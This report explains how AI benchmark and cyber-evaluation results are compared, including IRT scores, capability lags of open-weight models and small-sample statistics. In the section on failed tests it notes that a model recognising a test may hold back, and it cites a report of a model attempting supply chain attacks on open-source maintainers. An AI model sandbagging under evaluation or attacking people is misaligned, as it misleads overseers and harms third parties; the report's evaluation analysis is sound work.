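Two evaluators can get very different results on what looks like the same test. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved just over 25% of FrontierMath. Epoch AI tested the released version in April 2025 and got about 10%. The gap is about four standard errors, too large to be due to chance. Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used stronger agent software, more computing time or a different set of problems (180 against Epoch AI's 290). The released model also differed from the one OpenAI had announced. Both figures may well have been accurate, but Epoch AI's was closer to what a customer would get, because OpenAI's came from an early version run with generous resources.

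A uniform harness makes scores easier to compare, and Artificial Analysis aims to use the same conditions for every model. But a common setup may suit some models better than others, such as those trained with similar tools. Letting each developer choose its own harness avoids that problem, but the scores then reflect engineering effort as well as the model. The best harness for a purchasing decision is the one the buyer will use, while judging danger requires the strongest one available, since an attacker would go beyond the default settings.

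### What the remedies cost

A tester can commit to a list of tests and settings before seeing any results, as CAISI does. This prevents the tester from dropping an unwelcome score and has almost no drawbacks at first, but the list becomes outdated. Artificial Analysis changed the tests in its index in June 2026 and again in October, partly because the old ones no longer separated the best models. A fixed list can also keep a faulty test in use. Baack and colleagues note that more than 60% of the mentions of Humanity's Last Exam in launch announcements came after reviewers reported in July 2025 that about 29% of its text-only chemistry and biology questions had answers that conflicted with published research. One compromise is to keep the list fixed for a set period and run the old and new lists together when it changes. Raschka's gallery shows scores from two versions of the Artificial Analysis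 index separately, so that readers don't mistake a change of tests for a change in a model.

Singh and colleagues want Arena to publish every result permanently, including those of unreleased variants, and to limit how many variants a developer can test at once. LMArena reported more than 300 pre-release tests alongside about 400 public models in *Celebrating Community Impact*. Publishing every result would let readers correct for the best-of-ten effect. It would also show competitors what a company is working on, and a company that objected could test privately instead, leaving outsiders with no information. Yang and Chen propose a milder step, asking developers for the number of variants and a record of how they chose them before seeing any results, but they admit that a declared number alone doesn't prove that the developer followed the procedure.

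Retesting the winner on fresh questions and reporting only the new score removes the inflation without revealing anything about the losers. Arena could do this by discarding the votes from before the release, but the score would be delayed by a few weeks and have wider error bars. A benchmark with a fixed set of questions would need a second set, which is expensive if experts have to write it.

Calculating a range of ranks takes only computing time. *ABAQUS* (2026), which ranks the world's languages by the digital resources available for them, recalculated its index under 1,000 random sets of weights and reported the range containing the middle 90% of each language's ranks. For languages near the bottom of its scale, the typical range was 514 places wide. A publisher of model rankings could do the same and write "between second and fifth" instead of "third".

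The width of such a range depends on how far the publisher lets the weights vary, so it isn't a confidence interval, though it looks like one. In Sha and Zhao's experiment, the leader changed in 12% of draws when the weights were nearly equal and in 63% when they were very uneven. The range also doesn't account for tests that the index leaves out. *Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing* (2026), a study of how models adapt their tone, reports the same check in a way that officials can use without knowing what a percentile is. It states that the top four and bottom two models stay in those groups under every rule the researchers tried, and that the order within the top three is an artifact of the weights.

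Some publishers are moving away from a single ranking. Arena said in August 2026 that one performance-only leaderboard was "no longer sufficient" for agents, and added categories and the cost of each task. A mathematical argument supports this when models that do better on one test tend to do worse on another. If two tests have a correlation of ρ across a group of models, no weighted average of them with positive weights can have a correlation above √((1 + ρ)/2) with both. Among 188 of the better-known models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, Sha and Zhao found a correlation of −0.64 between a mathematics test and a test of reasoning about stories. That gives a ceiling of 0.42, so the average was a poor guide to at least one of the two. Across all 4,576 models, where large models tended to beat small ones at everything, the correlation was about +0.5 and the ceiling 0.87, so a single ranking was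 much more informative.

If a publisher doesn't rank the models, readers have to weigh the results themselves. A ministry with no technical staff would have to decide how much coding matters relative to science, and a reporter on deadline would probably just count how many categories each model won. The publisher can help by offering rankings for a few specific uses, such as office work or software maintenance, and giving the weights behind each.

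## How is "months behind the frontier" calculated, and how certain is it?

A capability lag is a composite index score converted into time. In May 2026, CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. Based on the results DeepSeek had chosen to report, the lag was about two months.

An evaluator can also report scores without converting them to months. CAISI (2025) published only a table of scores for Kimi K2 Thinking, another Chinese model. A single number of months would have averaged very different results. On a set of mathematics problems, Kimi scored 93.1% and OpenAI's GPT-5, then three months old, scored 91.8%. On a set of hacking challenges, Kimi scored 40.0% and GPT-5 scored 73.5%.

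### From test results to an ability score

CAISI applied item response theory (IRT) to individual tasks, using results from 35 models on 16 benchmarks, including the nine it reported for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Each model has an ability θ (theta), each task has a difficulty δ (delta), and the model's chance of solving the task is

p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

The function σ turns any number into a probability. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. The chance is 73% if the model's ability is one unit higher than the difficulty, and 88% if it is two units higher. The software searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit the whole table of results.

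Only the difference between θ and δ matters, so CAISI was free to choose the zero point and the units. On its scale, as in chess ratings, a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by ten, and a 200-point lead multiplies them by about three. The scores, with 95% confidence intervals, were 1260 ± 28 for GPT-5.5, 999 ± 27 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 800 ± 28 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. With its 460-point lead over DeepSeek, GPT-5.5 should have about a 93% chance of solving a task that DeepSeek has an even chance of solving.

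CAISI gave equal weight to each of its five domains, and to each benchmark within a domain. ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, was the only abstract reasoning test in the results, so it counted as much as the three mathematics tests together.

This version of IRT gives the same ability estimate to two models that took the same tests and got the same weighted score, even if they solved different tasks. The result is close to a weighted average on a stretched scale. Unlike an average, IRT can estimate missing scores, and CAISI used it to estimate DeepSeek's score on the hacking challenges.

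### From ability to months

DeepSeek V4 Pro was released on 24 April 2026. CAISI found that it performed about as well as GPT-5, released on 7 August 2025, and rounded the time between the two releases to eight months. CAISI also drew straight trend lines through the leading American models and the leading Chinese ones, and found the Chinese line roughly eight months behind.

The published intervals allow a rough estimate of the error. If GPT-5 stood near 800, the American frontier gained 460 points in about eight months, or 58 points a month. Suppose that GPT-5's score has the same ±28 margin as DeepSeek's and that the two errors are independent. The margin on the lag is then

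√(28² + 28²)/58 ≈ 0.7 months

That would put the lag between about seven and nine months, but the calculation omits any error in the trend and takes CAISI's list of tests as given.

The trend affects the estimated lag more than sampling noise does. The blog post *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) measured the lag of Kimi K3, a Chinese model from July 2026, against both neighboring American models and national trend lines. On the Artificial Analysis index, Kimi K3 fell between two American models that were 1.2 and 1.6 months old, but the trend lines were 2.9 months apart. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), using a preliminary score, the neighboring models gave a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months and the trend lines gave 6.1. Switching to trend lines added 1.4 months to the post's central estimate on the Artificial Analysis index and 0.8 months on the ECI.

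Neither method is clearly right. When a model is matched to its neighbors, a small change in its score can make the lag jump, because companies release models in steps. A trend line smooths out the steps, but it also hides a real break, such as a Chinese model that is far better than its predecessors. The trend line also depends on where it starts. In its later assessment of GLM-5.2, CAISI fitted its lines only to models from OpenAI's o1 onwards, because that was when leading models began to reason at length before answering.

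### Why eight months and not two

The difference between CAISI's figure and DeepSeek's comes from the tests, not from sampling noise. By DeepSeek's data, its model was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. On CAISI's scale, Opus 4.6 is 199 points ahead of DeepSeek's model, five times the margin of error on the difference between their scores. The last column shows how much each test would count if these nine were the only ones.

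| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 (puzzles) | 46% | 63% | 20% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 32% | 46% | 20% |
| PortBench (programming) | 44% | 60% | 10% |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 74% | 79% | 10% |
| FrontierScience | 74% | 72% | 10% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 90% | 91% | 10% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 97% | 92% | 7% |
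| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96% | 95% | 7% |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 96% | 94% | 7% |

DeepSeek beat Opus 4.6 on four of the nine tests but trails by 7.7 points in a weighted average. That gap comes from the tests in the first three rows of the table, because the differences on the other six almost exactly cancel out. CAISI's results agree with DeepSeek's on those six, so the dispute is about how much to trust the first three.

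Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, a newsletter on open-weight models, objected that CAISI had extrapolated the hacking score from a subset, that PortBench is private to CAISI, and that CAISI scored ARC-AGI-2 differently from the public leaderboard. They also objected that CAISI gave every model the same basic agent and a fixed budget, whereas programmers use products such as Claude Code, which models are trained to work with. Brand thinks open models are closer to the frontier than the benchmarks suggest, while Lambert thinks they are further away.

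The objection to how ARC-AGI-2 was scored is the weakest of these, since CAISI applied the same rule to every model. The objection to the extrapolated hacking score is more serious because that score affects the estimate so much. Keeping PortBench private helps prevent models from being trained on its questions, but it also makes the results harder for outsiders to check.

Independent evidence shows a longer lag on private tests. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, measured the time from when a closed model first passed a threshold, usually set at every 5% of the score, to when an open model did. For example, DeepSeek R1 passed several thresholds 4.3 months after o1-preview passed them in September 2024. The lag had reached eight to ten months on the eight private benchmarks, compared with four to six months on the nine public ones.

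This makes CAISI's eight-month estimate look typical for a private test, and it is consistent with the suspicion that open-model developers train harder on public benchmarks. But the private figure may be too high. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, and a faulty setup can lower the score. OpenAI's access to FrontierMath, one of the private tests, could also have helped closed models pass its thresholds early. CAISI avoided the hosting problem by running DeepSeek V4 Pro on servers it controlled and reproducing DeepSeek's published result on GPQA Diamond.

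CAISI's other main safeguard, committing to its list of benchmarks in advance, doesn't make the list neutral. If CAISI had committed to only mathematics and science benchmarks, it would have found DeepSeek about level with a model less than three months old. But it would have learned little from that comparison, because both models scored close to the maximum.

### Does item response theory suit AI models?

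Psychologists designed IRT for exams in which thousands of people answer a few dozen questions. In AI benchmarks, a few dozen models attempt thousands of tasks. The models' abilities may also fall into clusters instead of following a bell curve.

Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, simulated results using realistic task difficulties and model abilities from six well-known benchmarks. They then checked how well four estimation tools recovered those difficulties and abilities under 18,000 sets of conditions. Traditional tools sometimes could not handle benchmarks of that size. Faster ones could, but their rankings could be unreliable when there were few models or when the models' abilities didn't follow a bell curve.

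CAISI used 35 models, a small set by the standards of human testing, and doesn't name the estimation tool in its appendices, so the criticism may well apply. The risk of a bad fit is smaller because CAISI chose the simplest version of IRT, which estimates only one number per task. The gap is also visible without IRT, since DeepSeek trailed Opus 4.6 by 14 to 17 percentage points on each of the three disputed tests. A bad fit could change the eight-month estimate, but it didn't cause the disagreement with DeepSeek.

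CAISI's simple version assumes that every task separates strong models from weak ones equally sharply, which is unlikely to be true of a badly written question. More elaborate versions estimate this sharpness, called discrimination, for each task. With those versions, as *Position* (2025) points out, two models with the same accuracy can get different ability estimates because they failed on different tasks. An official might find this difference hard to explain to a minister.

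The formula also assumes that one number describes a model. If that were true, a model 199 points ahead would lead on every test, apart from noise. Some of DeepSeek's four wins over Opus 4.6 are small enough to be noise, but DeepSeek was consistently level or better in mathematics and well behind in puzzles and hacking. The ±28 error bar describes how precisely CAISI estimated the average of these results, not how much those results differ.

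Epoch AI's index, which fits whole benchmark scores instead of single tasks, has much wider intervals. In the data Epoch AI published with its May estimate, the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6, with an interval from 148.4 to 159.3. GPT-5.5 scored 8.2 points higher than GPT-5 and came out eight and a half months later, so at that pace the interval spans about 11 months of progress. That overstates the uncertainty about the lag. Nearly all the intervals extend further up than down, which suggests that the models share much of the error, and shared error cancels when one model's score is subtracted from another's.

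### Other estimates

The estimated gap for a single model can depend on how it is measured. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) covers only hacking. The institute gave models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and a 32-step simulated attack on a company network. It then looked for earlier closed models that had done about as well. GLM-5.2 matched a model four months older on the short tasks and one almost seven months older on the simulated attack. The institute's headline figure of "4 to 7 months" is the range between these two kinds of test, though readers could easily mistake it for a confidence interval.

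Several people have calculated lags from Artificial Analysis's work. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a website by yaroslavvb, dates each open-weight model by the first closed model with the same index score. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) uses the same approach with the firm's Progress Index, which he chose because it keeps a common scale over time. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used a special version of Epoch AI's index to calculate the lag for cyber alone. UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) is based on three newer and better-defended networks.

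| Model | Tests | Source | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Developer's choice | DeepSeek's data, according to CAISI | about 2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Artificial Analysis index | yaroslavvb | 2.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Short hacking tasks | UK AISI | 5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five domains | CAISI | about 8 |
| GLM-5.2 | Artificial Analysis index | yaroslavvb | 3.4 |
| GLM-5.2 | Hacking | CAISI | about 4 |
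| GLM-5.2 | Hacking | UK AISI | 4 to 7 |
| GLM-5.2 | Several domains | CAISI | about 6 |
| GLM-5.3 | Hacking | Barry | 6 to 7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Progress Index | Raschka | 2.1 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Simulated networks | UK AISI | 4 to 5 |

Estimates for DeepSeek V4 Pro range from two to eight months. The model and its release date are the same in all four rows, so time can't explain any of the difference. This six-month range is more than four times the full width of the interval from sampling noise. Estimates based on Artificial Analysis are the shortest for every model in the table with more than one independent estimate.

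The most reassuring agreement is on hacking. CAISI fitted a separate scale for cyber tests and found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6. UK AISI found the same using a different set of short tasks. Officials can therefore trust the hacking estimate of "about four months, longer for extended attacks" more than any figure for overall capability.

These sources compare different groups. CAISI compares China with the United States, while most of the others compare open-weight models with closed ones. The best open-weight models have usually been Chinese, so the two comparisons tend to give the same result, but they can differ. Amazon's Ergo, for example, is both American and open-weight, and Raschka put it 175 days behind at its release.

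They also count from different dates. Raschka counts from the day the public could download a model's weights, and scaling01 counts from the day its maker announced it. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December, although neither its score nor the older closed model's had changed. Between releases, a lag grows by one day every day, so within a month or so a figure without a date is ambiguous by more than the sampling noise.

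The lag is measured from when a company releases a closed model rather than when it finishes building it. According to scaling01, Anthropic's employees could use Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before its launch. Counting from that date would add six weeks to the lag of any model that later matched it. The same could apply to Chinese companies, which may also have stronger models they haven't released.

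### Has the gap really changed?

Estimates of the lag can show a change over time only if the method stays the same, and UK AISI's figures come closest to meeting that condition. The institute measured a lag in hacking of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, and of 4 to 7 months in July 2026. In December it judged that the gap had "broadly held". This is fair evidence that the lag shrank and then stopped shrinking, although the 2025 results come from internal tests and the December results from new networks.

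Researchers don't even agree on whether open-weight models' lag in overall capability is growing or shrinking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average lag of three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. *How far behind are open models* found that the gap was smallest in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and has grown since. The yaroslavvb site shows it shrinking from 9.8 months in December 2024 to 2.2 in April 2026. Raschka's figures for the lag at release show no steady trend: 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek R1 and 95 for Kimi K3.

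CAISI's estimate of the gap fell from about eight months in May, when it matched DeepSeek V4 Pro to GPT-5, to about six in July, when it matched GLM-5.2 to GPT-5.2. GLM-5.2 led DeepSeek V4 Pro by only a little on most tests, which is not much for the four months of American progress between GPT-5 and GPT-5.2. Some of the two-month drop probably comes from a change in the tests rather than from China catching up. The July results left out ARC-AGI-2, which had a fifth of the weight in May and on which DeepSeek did badly.

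Even with a fixed method, a lag in months can shrink while the gap in ability grows. A gap of 460 points is eight months if the frontier gains 58 points a month, but four if it gains 115. Stanford HAI's AI Index found that the leading models drew closer in performance during 2025, but it was describing scores, which don't convert to time at a constant rate. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) reported an average gap of eight ECI points and compared it to the step from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. A reader who looked up their release dates would conclude that the lag was eight and a half months, not four.

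Mozilla, which campaigns for open software, shows the conversion in *The state of open source AI* (2026), using METR's data on the length of tasks that models can complete. It estimated that this length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models and that open models are 4.4 months behind, which means closed models can handle tasks 1.74 times as long. If the length for closed models doubled every three months, the same ratio would be a lag of only 2.4 months.

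### How long until open models catch up?

All these figures measure past lags, meaning how old a closed model was when an open one matched it. UK AISI treats the lag as preparation time for defenders, who want to know how soon anyone will be able to download a model with today's best hacking abilities. Past lags predict this only if the lag stays constant. The institute warned that its July result did not predict how soon open models would match Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which had made unusually large jumps that spring.

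To estimate the forward-looking lag, scaling01 extended the Chinese trend line on Epoch AI's index until it reached Mythos Preview's estimated score. The line reaches that score in March 2027, 11 months after Mythos Preview's launch, with a 90% interval of roughly 9 to 14 months. In the same article, the backward-looking lag for Kimi K3 on the same index was about five months.

Hacking ability, at least, has spread faster than the forecast for overall capability. By November 2026, seven months after Mythos Preview launched, anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro. It performed about as well on UK AISI's three new networks as Claude Mythos 5, a later Anthropic model from June. Neither model completed the institute's hardest network.

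## What can be said when a security test has only a few attempts?

A full simulated attack can take a model more than a day and cost hundreds of dollars, so testers may run it only ten or twelve times. One extra success can then raise the success rate by ten percentage points. Officials often need these results quickly. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, for example, came out on 23 July 2026, a week after the model's launch and four days before the planned release of its weights.

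The two institutes found Kimi K3 well behind the leading American models in hacking but ahead of GLM-5.2. One of their two tests, ExploitBench, measures how well models turn software flaws into working attacks. It used 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, GLM-5.2 scored 24.4% and the leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The final stage of each attack is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker hijack the target. Kimi K3 reached it on none of the 41 tasks, while the leading models reached it on an average of 20.

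The second test was The Last Ones, UK AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a company network. It involves about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed it in one of ten attempts, and the best closed models completed it in six and seven of ten.

CAISI also placed Kimi K3 on its scale of overall hacking ability, with a wider interval than the other models. It based this estimate on ExploitBench alone, because the way the model was hosted limited which tests the institutes could run. The other models' scores came from more tasks in more areas. The wider interval reflects the small number of tasks, but it can't show how Kimi K3 would do at kinds of hacking that ExploitBench doesn't test.

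### Zero in 41 and one in ten

The usual formula gives a score of zero no margin of error, as it did for GPT-5.5's perfect mathematics score. It is better to ask how high the true success rate could be before 41 straight failures became implausible. If the true rate is p, the chance of 41 straight failures is (1 − p)⁴¹. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 7%, so the result rules out only rates above about 7%. Dividing three by the number of attempts gives a quick approximation of this limit.

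The 7% limit applies only if the 41 tasks are like a random sample of the flaws an attacker would use. They all come from one piece of software, V8, so the limit may not hold for a bank's payment system. Even for V8, a 7% success rate would give an attacker who tried the model on ten such flaws about an even chance of at least one complete attack. Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that GPT-6 Astra later scored 100% on ExploitBench. By the same arithmetic, that score is compatible with a failure rate of up to 7%.

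When one of ten attempts succeeds, the usual formula gives a range for the success rate of −9% to 29%, which includes impossible negative values. The Wilson interval runs from about 2% to 40%.

| Successes in ten attempts | Measured rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (Kimi K3) | 10% | 2% to 40% |
| 3 | 30% | 11% to 60% |
| 6 | 60% | 31% to 83% |
| 7 | 70% | 40% to 89% |

*Fisher's exact test* compares two small counts directly. Kimi K3 and the best closed model together succeeded in eight of 20 attempts. If they were equally good, any eight of the 20 attempts would be equally likely to be the successful ones, and Kimi K3 would have at most one success about 1% of the time. Including equally lopsided results in the other direction raises the figure to 2%, which is below the customary 5% threshold. Against the model with six successes, the figure is about 6%, just above the threshold.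 Kimi K3 is very probably less reliable than both, but the test can't show by how much.

A doubled success rate can also be luck. Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* described a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview as a "breakthrough". That version completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, compared with three of ten for the earlier version. Two equally good versions would differ by at least that much about 37% of the time. Reliably detecting a rise from 30% to 60% would take about 40 attempts with each version. The newer version also completed an industrial control network in three of ten attempts, and no earlier model had completed it at all. This is stronger evidence that it had improved, though three in ten against none in ten is not statistically significant on its own either.

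### What the number of steps adds

If evaluators count only completed attacks, an attempt that stops at step 31 of 32 scores the same as one that stops at step 2. The average number of steps completed uses more of the evidence. Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps, GLM-5.2 averaged 11 and the leading American models averaged 28.5.

One of Kimi K3's ten attempts reached step 32, so the other nine must have averaged about 15 steps. If the 28.5-step average comes from the two models with six and seven completions, their failed attempts averaged 22 steps, which means Kimi K3 got stuck earlier on average as well as finishing less often.

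The assessment gives no margin of error for these averages. If each model's attempts had a standard deviation of eight steps, the gap of 11.5 steps would be about three standard errors. Even with the widest possible spread, where every attempt stopped either at the start or at the end, the gap would be 1.9 standard errors. Kimi K3's results were almost certainly less spread out than that, because only one attempt reached the end. The six-step lead over GLM-5.2 is less certain, because it would be only 1.7 standard errors with a standard deviation of eight steps and ten attempts each.

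The average also lets policymakers compare models that rarely or never finish. Blockport's *Claude Mythos completes simulated attack, solves 73% of CTFs* reports that, on the same network, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps and the first version of Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22. Kimi K3's average is close to that of Opus 4.6. But the steps are not equally hard, and one difficult step can stop many attempts at the same point, so averaging half as many steps does not make a model half as dangerous.

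### Why a failed test gives only a lower bound

A successful attack proves that a model can carry out that attack under the test conditions, but a failed one may have causes other than lack of ability. The institutes stopped each attempt at The Last Ones after 100 million tokens, and a model that ran out might have finished with more. Better software tools could also help a model succeed. A model that refuses to attack would fail even if it knew how, so the institutes switched off the safeguards around the American models. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. A model that recognizes a test may also hold back or behave more cautiously than it would in use.

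Testers can reduce these problems with larger budgets, better tools and checks of the logs, but they can't rule out that someone else could get the model to do more. This matters especially for an open-weight model, because anyone who downloads it can train it further. UK AISI, as quoted by Blockport, described Mythos Preview as "at least capable" of attacking small, weakly defended systems once it had access to the network.

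The lower bound applies to networks like the simulated one. The Last Ones has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and it contains a route planted for the attacker. The test can therefore overestimate a model's chances against a company that actively defends its network. It can also underestimate what the model could do with better tools.

### Which end of the interval to use

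Which end matters depends on what happens if the official is wrong. Suppose that a precaution costs C whether or not the model is dangerous, and that a missed danger costs L. If the precaution prevents the harm, it is worth taking when

probability of danger > C/L

If missing a danger would be 20 times as bad as taking the precaution, the threshold for taking it is a 5% chance of danger. Suppose also that a success rate above 7% on flaws like ExploitBench's would count as dangerous. Kimi K3 failed every task, but if all rates were equally likely before the test, there is still about a 5% chance that its true rate is above 7%, which puts the official almost exactly at the threshold.

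An official who wants to avoid missing a danger should therefore look at the upper end of the interval, which is 40% for Kimi K3 on The Last Ones. Attackers can also retry. At the measured rate of 10%, ten independent attempts would give a 65% chance of at least one success, although on a real network the first failure might alert the defenders. A mistake is more serious for open-weight models because nobody can recall the downloaded copies. The Decoder quotes UK AISI's warning of "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

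The lower end of the range matters most to an official who wants to use the model. A ministry planning to have Kimi K3 probe its network for weaknesses should allow for a success rate as low as 2%.

Always assuming the worst would make a barely tested model look more dangerous than a thoroughly tested one, because three failures in three attempts leave room for a true success rate of 63%. A false alarm can keep a useful model from people who need it and make officials less likely to believe the next warning. When there is time, testing more is better than continuing to assume danger. If a model failed 410 tasks instead of 41, the upper limit on its true success rate would fall from 7% to 0.7%.

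### Test conditions that belong in the headline

Success in every attempt needs the same care. In December, UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported tests on a simulated company network that had stronger security than The Last Ones and no planted attack route. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) explained that an unrelated infrastructure failure stopped the twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

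The main problem here is that all 12 attempts were on the same network, so they are much weaker evidence about other well-defended companies. The small number of attempts matters less. Twelve successes in 12 attempts rule out a true success rate below about 78% on this network. If GPT-5.6 Sol had made only two attempts and failed both, the difference between it and GPT-6.2 Astra would still have been statistically significant.

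The test conditions limit what the result means for the public. AISI switched off the models' safeguards, and the abstract of its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) warns that the results do not reflect performance with them on. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team monitored the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same head start, the comparison between the models still holds, but the test can't show how often either would succeed without it.

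A headline can also report only the best attempt. The headline of Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the time of the fastest of the 12 attempts, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The article reports that the median was 15.4 hours and $168. The shorter time is useful to a defender who wants to know how fast an attack could be, but it isn't typical.

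A fair one-sentence summary would be: "With its safeguards off, GPT-6.2 Astra broke into one simulated, undefended company network in all 12 attempts, usually in about 15 hours, with a head start from a setup error." Omitting the disabled safeguards or the lack of defenders would change what a minister thinks the public version can do. The network's name and the exact cost can go in the next paragraph.

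### Few long tasks: METR's time horizon

A shortage of long tests also affects METR's chart of *time horizons*, which expresses ability as the length of task a model can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which the model has an even chance of success. METR pays professionals to do most of the tasks, runs the model six times on each and fits a curve to the results:

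p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the 50% horizon, and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1, a model with an eight-hour horizon at 50% reliability has a two-hour horizon at 80%.

The estimates for the best models are very uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explained that the model had solved most of the tasks and that the human times for long tasks were more often guesses. Only 31 of the 228 tasks took eight hours or more (METR, 2026). The horizon had been doubling about every four months, and at that rate the interval covers nearly 15 months of progress. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with those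 tasks.

METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cited a report that GPT-6 Astra could now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, but gave no interval. A forty-hour week would be well inside the earlier interval for Opus 4.6.

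METR (2026) calculates its published intervals by resampling the tasks and attempts, but treats the human times as exact. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that allowing for uncertainty in those times widened the intervals by 14%, and that a systematic error in them could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, so the trend is more reliable than any one model's horizon. Equal ratios of time are also not equal steps in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

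*METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) summarizes an MIT Technology Review article that noted people often misinterpret METR's time horizon chart. A two-hour horizon refers to how long a person would need for a task, not how long a model can work alone, and models usually finish faster. It is also a mistake to assume that a model will eventually succeed if it keeps trying. GPT-5's horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes, but on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded on a third, always failed on a third and had mixed results on the rest.

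A third mistake is to apply the horizon to all work. METR's tasks are mostly self-contained programming problems with clear measures of success. For the November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolated METR horizons with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% reliability, the extrapolations were 33 and 41 times as long as the companies' figures. Because the comparison uses extrapolations instead of METR's measurements, it is stronger evidence against extending the chart to office work than against the measurements.

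## How do journalists and officials read these results?

The most direct evidence comes from interviews, though mostly with engineers and researchers. For *More than Marketing?*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 people in the United States in September 2024, eight of whom worked on products, eight in research and three in policy. All of them used benchmarks to compare models, but few took a score as an absolute measure of what a model could do. A low score was more likely to rule a model out than a high score was to get it approved. One software developer had never seen anyone decide whether to launch a product because of a benchmark. A research scientist who built safety tests had heard people propose making launch decisions that way, and found it worrying.

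For policy work, the main complaint was that comparing models does not show what they can do in absolute terms. One of the three policy interviewees argued that a benchmark meant to inform society's response to AI has to show this. A model that ranks tenth may still be able to help an attacker, and the top-ranked model may be too unreliable for a hospital to use. An engineer in the study compared a benchmark score to body weight, which is useful for tracking one person from week to week but is a poor guide to which of two people is healthier.

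Benchmarks have changed a lot since 2024, and three people are too few to represent a profession. Two of the three were also research scientists, so they knew far more about testing than most legislators do.

Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026), in *The Trust Paradox*, interviewed six graduate students and two postdoctoral researchers in computer science, recruited through the University of Waterloo in Canada and personal contacts. According to the paper, all eight distrusted leaderboards but kept using them as a rough guide. However, its tallies record this attitude for only six, and only three used a leaderboard to narrow down their choice of model. Five had known little or nothing about leaderboards beforehand, and seven relied mainly on recommendations from colleagues.

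All eight participants preferred rankings based on human votes, such as Arena's, to rankings based on fixed tests. One participant didn't understand what a score of 68% or 72% meant on MMLU, a well-known test of general knowledge. A vote between two answers is easier to picture. If people with graduate training in computer science find a percentage hard to interpret, a political reporter may well prefer an Arena rank for the same reason. That is a guess, because neither study interviewed reporters or elected officials.

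Neither study tested whether an error bar changes what a reader concludes. Published articles and letters are weaker evidence because they show what a writer kept from a source, but not what the writer or readers understood.

### DeepSeek V4 and the eight months

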